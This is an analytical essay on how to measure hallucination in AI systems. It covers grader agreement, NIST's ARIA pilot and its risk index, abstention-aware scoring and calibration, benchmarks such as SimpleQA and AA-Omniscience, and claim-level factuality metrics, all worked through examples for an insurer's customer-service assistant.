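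Low agreement can also mean that the graders lack information. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) had outsiders rate other people's conversations with recommender systems. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28 for accuracy and 0.14 for how human the system seemed, below the customary minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. The study attributes low agreement in such tasks partly to genuine differences in perception. I expect accuracy is especially hard for outsiders to judge if it means that a recommendation suited someone else's taste. Averaging over raters raised the reliability of the accuracy ratings from 0.30 for a single rater to 0.69 for the group, but it can't make up for information that none of the raters had.

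### Getting to a verdict

The easiest remedy is to narrow the condition. Graders are likely to disagree about whether "the answer misleads the customer about the fence", but they have little room to disagree about whether "the customer asked about an item that the policy excludes, and the answer doesn't mention the exclusion". Each narrowing lets through some misleading answers that the broader wording would have caught, so it makes sense to narrow a condition only where graders actually disagree.

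Graders also need an "unable to determine" option. Otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses count as verdicts in the failure rate. Some graders will use the option to avoid hard work, so the insurer can require a reason each time, such as "the clause is ambiguous" or "I don't have the customer's policy", and report the undecided share next to the failure rate. Leaving undecided answers out of the calculation would assume that they fail about as often as the rest, which is unlikely because the hard answers are the ones left undecided.

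In a calibration session, graders separately mark the same small batch of answers, compare their verdicts, and write each ruling into the grading guide. Ana and Ben might agree that, under condition 4, a deadline counts as a policy condition whenever the customer needs it to exercise a right. They should then measure their agreement on new answers, because on the old batch they could agree just by remembering the rulings. Calibration can also raise kappa without improving the verdicts, for example if Ana is senior and Ben learns to defer to her.

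The last step is adjudication, in which a third person decides the remaining cases. Suppose a senior handler reviews the 16 answers on which Ana and Ben disagreed, fails 6, passes 7, and judges that 3 depend on ambiguous clauses. Adding the 4 answers that both graders failed gives 10 failures out of 200, or 5 per cent. The rate would be 6.5 per cent if all 3 ambiguous answers also counted as failures. The insurer should keep the original verdicts, and the adjudicator should also check a sample of the 180 answers that both graders passed, because two people with the same training can easily miss the same exclusion.

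### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has faced most of these difficulties itself. Its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) observes what happens when people use AI applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025).

The pilot had three scenarios, each of which stood in for a risk that would be hard or unsafe to test directly:

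| Scenario | What the application should do | Example of a failure | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing who dies | Release of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to the user's diet and preferences | Suggesting nuts to someone with a nut allergy | Worse performance for some groups of users |
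| Pathfinder | Give factual travel information | Sending someone by train from San Diego to Honolulu | Confidently stated falsehoods |

Each application went through three levels of testing. In *model testing*, NIST ran a fixed script of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning their own trip. The red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires about what they saw.

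Pathfinder is the scenario closest to hallucination. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) prohibits "confidently stated non-factual content" in this scenario and permits factual content. Its example of a failure is a confident statement that the flight from Los Angeles to Sydney takes three hours. This rule is a failure condition of the kind that NIST's framework leaves organisations to write for themselves. But it has the same gap as NIST's definition of confabulation, because it neither prohibits nor permits a hedged error such as "I think it takes about three hours".

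Answers to some of the scripted prompts were hard to grade, for reasons the insurer would recognise. One prompt was a question about whether Uber would be cheaper than public transport for a group of four, which depends on fares that change by the hour. Another was a request for recommended activities at Baltimore's Inner Harbor, which is largely a matter of opinion.

The planners seem to have moved closer to fact-checking during 2024. *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, June 2024) called "ground truth"-style evaluations irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of general-purpose models. By December, the design document said that annotators, who labelled the conversations, needed facts to decide whether an application had broken a rule. The later position is surely right, because an annotator can't mark the three-hour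 flight to Sydney as an error without knowing roughly how far away Sydney is.

### What the annotators decided

Under the design document, annotators train on examples and have to pass a test. They judge only what is in the conversation, without guessing at the user's intentions, and nobody tells them which level of testing it came from. They discuss hard cases regularly and try to settle disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they can't agree, NIST keeps the separate verdicts instead of taking a majority vote. Senior annotators check a sample.

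In the pilot reported in NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025), seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. Four of them worked on risk assessment, which included judging whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content.

| Verdict on the guardrail question | Before calibration | Calibrated set |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, a violation | 185 | 49 |
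| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | none |

Before calibration, annotators who reached the question could not answer it 15 per cent of the time. The violation rate depends heavily on how those 111 undecided verdicts are counted. Violations make up 25 per cent of all 741 verdicts, 29 per cent if the undecided ones are excluded, and 40 per cent if they are all counted as violations. In the calibrated set, the rate is 18 per cent.

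Calibration may have removed many false alarms, but the calibrated set has only 267 verdicts, so its mix of dialogues may also be different. Merging several annotators' verdicts on one dialogue into a single verdict would shrink the total, and so would leaving out cases that nobody could settle. If hard cases were left out, the 18 per cent describes the easier ones. None of these percentages estimates the rate in ordinary use, because the dialogues included red teaming, in which people were trying to cause violations.

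### How Application A got 2.88

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The pilot report works through three examples. The relevant one here is Application A, which was tested on Pathfinder.

| Level of testing | Annotators' score | Users' score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
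| Model testing | 0.72 | none | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| **Overall** | | | **2.88** |

Each combined score is the mean of individual item scores. In model testing, annotators' labels produced scores of 0 for failing to operate as claimed, not addressing the query and outdated information, 3.00 for guardrail violations, and 0.62 for user dissatisfaction, for a mean of 0.72. Red teaming's score of 2.88 is the mean of 3.52 and 2.24, and field testing's 2.36 is the mean of 3.06 and 1.67. The overall score is the highest of the three combined scores, which is red teaming's 2.88.

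*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms this method. It lists means at the lower levels and a maximum at the top, with medians for some of the field-testing scores. The users' score of 1.67, for example, is the median of five item scores (1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 3.33 and 3.33) whose mean is 2.33.

Taking the maximum stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. If NIST had averaged the three levels, Application A would have scored 1.99. But taking the maximum also means one unreliable measurement can determine the overall score. Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.30 overall because of its model-testing result, but only 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high model-testing scores came from small samples.

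The choice between mean and median can matter just as much. Application B, tested on TV Spoilers, scored 4.29 overall. That score came from field testing, its highest-scoring level, where the users' item scores had a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean instead would lower the field-testing score to about 3.46. Red teaming would then be the highest level, and the overall score would drop to 3.55.

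### Annotators and users on the same field tests

The evaluation plan proposed looking for a "perception gap" between what an application did and what its users noticed. Application A seems to have one, since annotators scored its field tests at 3.06 and users scored them at 1.67. A likely explanation is that travellers who ask for a route usually don't know it, so a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one.

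I don't think these two numbers show that, however. Part of the gap arises because the annotators' 3.06 is a mean and the users' 1.67 is a median. Comparing the means shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 0.73. The rest comes from one item, "low-value information", which annotators scored at 7.41 and which the users' questionnaire didn't include. Without that item, the annotators' mean is 2.34, almost identical to the users' 2.33.

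The 7.41 score is doubtful. Under the design document, only dialogues with a guardrail violation went on to the category that contains this item, so the score would describe only conversations that had already gone wrong. The item's field-testing scores were also nearly the same for all three applications (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42), though the applications did quite different jobs.

On the items closest to hallucination, annotators and users barely differed. Annotators' verdicts on guardrail violations came to 3.42, and users' answers on whether the application had given them travel information that wasn't factual came to 3.33. This match is less impressive than it looks, because users answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and plain "disagree" converts to 3.33 on a scale of 0 to 10. The typical user therefore denied that the application had given them false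 information, but that answer counted as a third of the maximum risk on the index.

### The limits NIST states

NIST warns against comparing the three applications' scores because each application did a different task. It says it still has to develop ways to capture measurement uncertainty and carry it through to the final score, and that it may weight some items more heavily than others. In the pilot, staff chose which questions counted toward the score only after testing was over. NIST suggests that future evaluations could choose them at the design stage, which would also remove the temptation to pick items that give a convenient result.

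Greenberg and colleagues say the index still needs formal validation and more consistent treatment of scales. They describe Application A's 2.88 as low risk and the other two scores as moderate. These labels have no stated cut-offs, because NIST doesn't define thresholds in its evaluations, according to the design document. The evaluation plan rules out using ARIA for reporting, oversight or certification.

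Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how well an AI system performs (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). This is a good reason to publish all the scores underlying the 2.88, as NIST did. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of such an evaluation for others to use.

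The annotators' verdicts are a better model for the insurer than the index. A score of 2.88 mixes false statements with stilted dialogue and unhelpful detail, so nobody can recover the number of wrong answers from it. The verdicts give a violation rate, 49 in 267, and the insurer could calculate the same kind of rate from its own assistant's answers.

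## Metrics for questions with one known answer

Grading is much easier when a question has one short, known answer. If a customer asks for the excess on a policy and the document says $500, the grader only has to compare the output with that reference answer and mark it as correct, wrong or an abstention. Several well-known hallucination benchmarks consist entirely of such questions, and their scores depend heavily on how they treat abstentions.

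### Four measures from three counts

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. Model A gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 500 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 400.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per question | wrong / all questions | 35% | 10% |
| Precision among attempted answers | correct / (correct + wrong) | 63% | 83% |
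| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 87.5% | 20% |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B does better on every measure that counts wrong answers. A developer could publish any of the last three measures as "the hallucination rate", with precision converted to the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Depending on the measure chosen, Model A's rate would be 35, 37 or 87.5 per cent, and Model B's would be 10, 17 or 20 per cent.

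The insurer's failure rate is wrong answers per question, because its denominator includes questions the system declined to answer. Precision matters more to a customer who already has an answer and is deciding whether to believe it.

The last measure describes what a model does when it doesn't give the right answer, but not how often that happens. A model that gets 990 questions right and 10 wrong scores 100 per cent, the worst possible result. A model that gets 10 right, gets 99 wrong and abstains on 891 scores 10 per cent, despite giving about ten times as many wrong answers.

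### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring gives a model no reason to abstain, since even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 paper on the subject, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

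*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, argues that these incentives affect the models themselves, because developers choose their data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. A benchmark that rewards guessing will therefore tend to produce models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The rubric for the tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

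They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the question set from Oumi's study. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

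The remedy is an old one from school examinations, which is to deduct marks for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for L:

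L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

With t = 0.75, model A scores 600 − 3 × 350 = −450, and model B scores 500 − 3 × 100 = +200. Model A would have scored higher, at 0, by abstaining on all 1,000 questions.

The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Model A attempts 350 more questions than Model B, and gives 100 more correct answers and 250 more wrong ones. Those extra attempts succeed 29 per cent of the time, so A scores higher only if t is below about 0.29. Someone who wants ideas to check might accept that success rate, but the insurer would not. Exactly where the insurer should set t is a business decision about what errors cost.

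### Telling the model the rules

Evaluations usually don't tell the model about penalties of this kind, so it cannot adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside the question. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

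| Model | Accuracy with no rule stated | Accuracy with the remedy | Net score with a penalty of 1 stated | Net score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy reduced errors in all four models, but anyone judging it by ordinary accuracy would have rejected it. When the models were told the penalty, the remedy improved every score. Telling them the penalty also helped without the remedy. With the same penalty applied whether or not it was stated, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, though, all four models had negative scores without the remedy, so they were still answering many questions they should have left unanswered.

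### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. The insurer gets many such questions, because customers ask about things that their policy does not mention.

Another objection is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less realistic. The paper concedes this but argues that a model has to guess how cautious to be when the penalty is unstated, and that a model which does well across several stated penalties has shown it can adjust its caution. The objection matters less for a business, which can write the threshold into the assistant's standing instructions.

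The harm from a wrong answer also varies by question. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for a lift, but a single penalty counts them equally. According to the 2025 paper, the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical for a general benchmark. The paper also describes "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" as a "false trichotomy" because they leave no room for a hedged answer, but presents them as better than having only the first two.

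The claim about causes is the weakest part of the argument. The experiment shows that a remedy for hallucination lowers accuracy scores, but not that developers have rejected such remedies for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so accuracy evidently wasn't the deciding factor in that case. The recommendation is sound even without the causal claim, because a buyer who ranks models by accuracy will still choose model A.

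### Calibration of stated confidence

The threshold rule works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

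where n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's actual accuracy and its average stated confidence.

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, all from overconfidence in the first group. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the assistant would still answer the questions in the first group and score 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, whereas abstaining would score 0.

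*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such overconfidence partly to training on human feedback, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is right. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and none had reported an accuracy of 30 per cent or more.

Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible error if it is always right. A more ordinary problem is that model A would be almost perfectly calibrated if it attached "63 per cent" to every answer it attempted, but its users would have no idea which answers to distrust.

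### SimpleQA and its successors

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. OpenAI's researchers chose hard questions because leading models already scored near the maximum on older sets. Some of the reference answers turned out to be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrects or removes faulty items, leaving 1,000 questions, and improves the instructions for the grading model.

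Another test, FACTS Parametric, uses questions that reflect the interests of many users. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), every answer must be supported by Wikipedia, which was probably in most models' training data. Every fact must also be stable, or tied to a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?", so that reference answers don't go out of date.

The benchmark that follows the argument about guessing most closely is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out the ambiguous and the easy ones. The models have no search or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. A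 grading model then marks each output correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is the penalty scheme with L = 1 and therefore t = 0.5. Model A would score 25 and model B 40.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

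They also publish a "hallucination rate", which is the last of the four measures above with partly correct answers added to the denominator. A model can have a good hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better rates, 26 per cent, and they class it among the more reliable models. But it gave fully correct answers to only 16 per cent of the questions. It was wrong on 26 per cent of the remaining 84 per cent, which is about 22 per cent of the whole test.

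Scores have since risen a great deal. On an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The two editions are not directly comparable, but because the second is harder, the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is probably larger than the 24-point difference in their scores.

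Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12 per cent wrong. The other 9 per cent are partly correct answers and abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of 12/21, or roughly 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4 per cent. A reader who saw only those two rates would think that Fable made fourteen times as many errors. But Carbon has a lower net score than Fable, which implies that its accuracy is also lower and that the real ratio is therefore smaller.

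Still, Carbon is wrong on at most about 4 per cent of all the questions, compared with 12 per cent for Fable. If the penalty rose from 1 to 3, Fable would lose another 24 points and Carbon at most about 8. That could reverse their order, so an insurer with a high threshold should not simply pick the top-ranked model.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8 per cent. In the earlier edition, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. Such models know little, so they probably achieved these rates by declining to answer almost every question.

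Memorised answers, a common worry with public benchmarks, don't seem to be a problem here. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, scores on the published questions averaged within 0.2 points of scores on the questions it keeps private.

### What the laboratories report

Developers publish their own hallucination figures in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. These figures are harder to compare than the leaderboard's because each company chooses its own tests and often doesn't publish the questions.

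OpenAI has mainly measured errors in answers to prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. AIgazine, a news site, reports figures from the card for GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded. A grading model with web access judged about 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims incorrect and found at least one major error in 5.8 per cent of its responses. For GPT-5 Thinking, the same comparison gave 1.1 and 7.3 per cent, whereas OpenAI's original GPT-5 card gave 4.5 and 4.8 per cent for what appears to be the same model. The rate of incorrect claims fell by three-quarters and the rate of responses with a major error rose by half, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading.

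Some of OpenAI's announcements have given only relative figures. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which tracks such claims, records that OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance. The rate could have fallen from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent or from 2 per cent to 0.95 per cent, and the insurer would need to know the actual rates.

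OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes an internal hallucination benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a difference between two models' scores might be due to chance.

Anthropic's cards make more use of closed-book questions, with scores that account for abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience among the tests. Answers are graded correct, incorrect or unsure, and a net score subtracts the incorrect ones. The card separates false statements about the world from "input hallucinations", which are about what the user has supplied. It also reports on whether the model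 goes along with a false premise in the question. This matters to the insurer because its customers will ask how to claim under cover they don't have.

Google's published results have focused more on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included several benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, and that SimpleQA accuracy was a headline figure in the 2025 launch of Gemini 3. In their own runs, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly and about 28 per cent incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience suggests that Google has since greatly changed this behaviour, although AA-Omniscience, unlike the standard SimpleQA prompt, explicitly invites models to abstain.

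### Web search and the insurer's own questions

Most of these tests don't allow web search, because they are meant to measure what a model has stored from training. With search on, the same questions are much easier and measure whether the model can find a suitable page and read it correctly. SimpleQA's questions and answers are freely available online, so a model with search could also find the answer key.

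Even when a model can search, accuracy scoring still favours a guess if the search finds nothing useful, as OpenAI's 2025 paper points out. Stored knowledge also remains useful. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

The insurer's assistant works from policy documents, so closed-book scores, which test memory, are a poor guide to its failure rate. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that a newly pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. An individual customer's policy probably doesn't appear there at all. The assistant has to find the right clause and report it accurately, and closed-book tests measure little of either skill.

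The choice of questions also determines much of the score. FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience use questions selected because models found them difficult, which is sensible for ranking models but raises the error rate above that of everyday use. Their questions also include all the necessary context, which lowers the error rate, whereas customers forget to say which policy they have. Because these differences have opposite effects, the insurer can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points. Rankings may not carry over either, since models from three different companies led in the six subject areas in the 2025 results.

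The insurer can borrow the method. It could collect 1,000 real customer questions that each have one short answer, 800 of which its documents answer and 200 of which they don't. The assistant should abstain on those 200. Suppose it abstains 190 times. If 150 of those abstentions are on the unanswerable questions, it is abstaining on most of the questions it should and withholding only 40 answers it could have given. If all 190 are on the other 800, it is refusing nearly a quarter of the questions it could answer and making up an answer to every question it can't. The overall abstention rate is 19 per cent in both cases, so the insurer should score the two groups separately.

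## Metrics for long answers, summaries and cited sources

Many customer questions have no single short answer. A customer who asks the insurer's assistant what a home policy covers might get four paragraphs with 20 claims, 3 of them wrong. The insurer counts this as one failed answer in its failure rate, but its engineers can learn more by scoring each claim separately.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

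Claim-level scoring has five steps:

1. *Split the answer into claims.* "Your policy covers burst pipes up to $10,000, less an excess of $500" contains three: the cover, the limit and the excess.
2. *Make each claim stand alone.* "The limit is $10,000" becomes "The limit for water damage under this customer's home policy is $10,000."
3. *Find evidence*, for instance in the policy document, an encyclopedia or a web search.
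4. *Label the claim* as supported, contradicted or neither. Many methods merge the last two labels into "not supported".
5. *Aggregate* the labels into a score for the answer, then average over answers.

The method owes most to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who had three AI systems write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score for one biography is its claim precision:

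precision = supported claims / all claims

ChatGPT averaged 58 per cent precision, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71 per cent. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 to 16 per cent as the subjects became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and the automated estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

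FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. The assumptions suit biographies fairly well but suit the insurer badly, because a wrong closing time would count as much as a wrong coverage limit, and last year's policy contradicts this year's.

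### Precision, recall and F1@K

If the assistant answers the question about the home policy with only "Your policy covers water damage", its precision is 100 per cent. A system can therefore score well on precision alone by saying little. FActScore also leaves abstentions out of the average, so a system can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

SAFE, an automated checker from 2024, addresses this by adding a measure of recall. It looks for evidence with Google Search, and its developers released it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

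precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. (It is 0 if no claim is supported.)

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | K | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paragraphs | 17 | 20 | 34 | 85% | 50% | 63% |
| One sentence | 1 | 1 | 34 | 100% | 3% | 6% |
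| Four paragraphs, lower K | 17 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 100% | 92% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same answer, and the bottom row's score is 29 points higher only because K is lower. According to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), SAFE sets K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so the target depends on how wordy those models were.

The choice between precision and F1@K can also change how models rank. When Bang and colleagues tested models on questions that called for at least a paragraph, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65 per cent and Qwen2.5-14B had 53 per cent. With K set to 32, Qwen led on F1@K by 60 to 59 because it supplied more supported claims.

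Recall@K also ignores which claims an answer contains. Seventeen true statements about the insurer's history would earn as much as seventeen about the customer's cover. Jafari and colleagues therefore replace K with a list of reference facts that a language model extracts from retrieved documents. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight:

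weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all reference facts

Suppose the reference facts are the water damage limit (weight 1), the exclusion for empty homes (weight 1) and the branch's opening hours (weight 0.25). An answer that gives the limit and the hours covers two of the three facts, or 67 per cent, but its weighted recall is 1.25 / 2.25, or 56 per cent.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for a mixed set of prompts, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The absolute figures also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 13 per cent on prompts about 183 people, whereas the older ChatGPT scored 58 per cent in Min and colleagues' study, which sampled the same number of people. Much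 of that gap probably comes from the evidence used for checking, since most of the claims that failed were missing from the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them.

People can also write the list of required facts. In the image-question part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, annotators mark which facts are essential to each answer, and a response passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on covering the essential facts (68 to 60 per cent) but lower on avoiding contradictions (57 to 65 per cent). This approach suits the insurer's condition on omissions because a claims handler can list just the exclusions that would reverse the answer to a common question, which are far fewer than all the points a good answer might include.

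### How claim splitting changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several claim splitters on the same biographies. Depending on the splitter, GPT-4's biographies yielded between 36 and 78 claims each and scored between 35.6 and 56.1 per cent. The lowest score came from a splitter based on sentence grammar, which turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". It also moved GPT-4 from first place to third. Without that splitter, the range is 51.1 to 56.1 per cent, which is still wide enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores.

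Splitting text into smaller claims can help a checker notice errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, a model that judges the whole claim at once may overlook a contradiction in the third. But splitting has no obvious stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually yield "California exists". Such trivial claims are almost always true, so they raise precision.

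Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes regulating something else and wrongly mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking each claim twice, as extracted and with all the missing context restored, and treating the omission as harmful if the verdict changes. "The limit is $10,000" would fail this test if the customer's policy had different limits for water and fire.

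Claimify, a tool that splits answers into claims, discards any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve from the question and surrounding text. This keeps bad claims out of the score, but the insurer should send the discarded sentences to a human grader, because an ambiguous sentence about cover can mislead a customer.

Two methods from August 2026 try to keep the context without giving up detail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a claim into a core statement and its qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes one core statement with two qualifiers, so an error in the year loses a third of the credit instead of all of it. On ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, a 2024 method that extracts only verifiable claims. Partial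 credit helps an engineer compare models, but it doesn't help a customer who is given the wrong limit with the correct clause number.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones into parts. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, this took about 21 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. If the insurer produced 10,000 answers a month of the same length as those in the test, *ElementCheck* would need about 210,000 searches and SAFE about 940,000.

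On sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of about 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A stronger checking model would probably do better, but a claim-level score still depends on the accuracy of its underlying labels.

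The source of evidence also affects the counts. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches, its count of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which matter more for a failure rate.

### Groundedness in summaries and retrieved documents

The insurer's assistant retrieves passages from policy documents and writes its answer from them. A groundedness metric compares the answer with those passages and needs no outside evidence. The simplest approach measures how similar the two texts are using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This works poorly because "the excess is $250" and "the excess is $500" have very similar embeddings. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that such a detector had a false positive rate of 100 per cent on HaluEval, a collection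 of realistic ChatGPT errors, meaning that it flagged every faithful answer as well.

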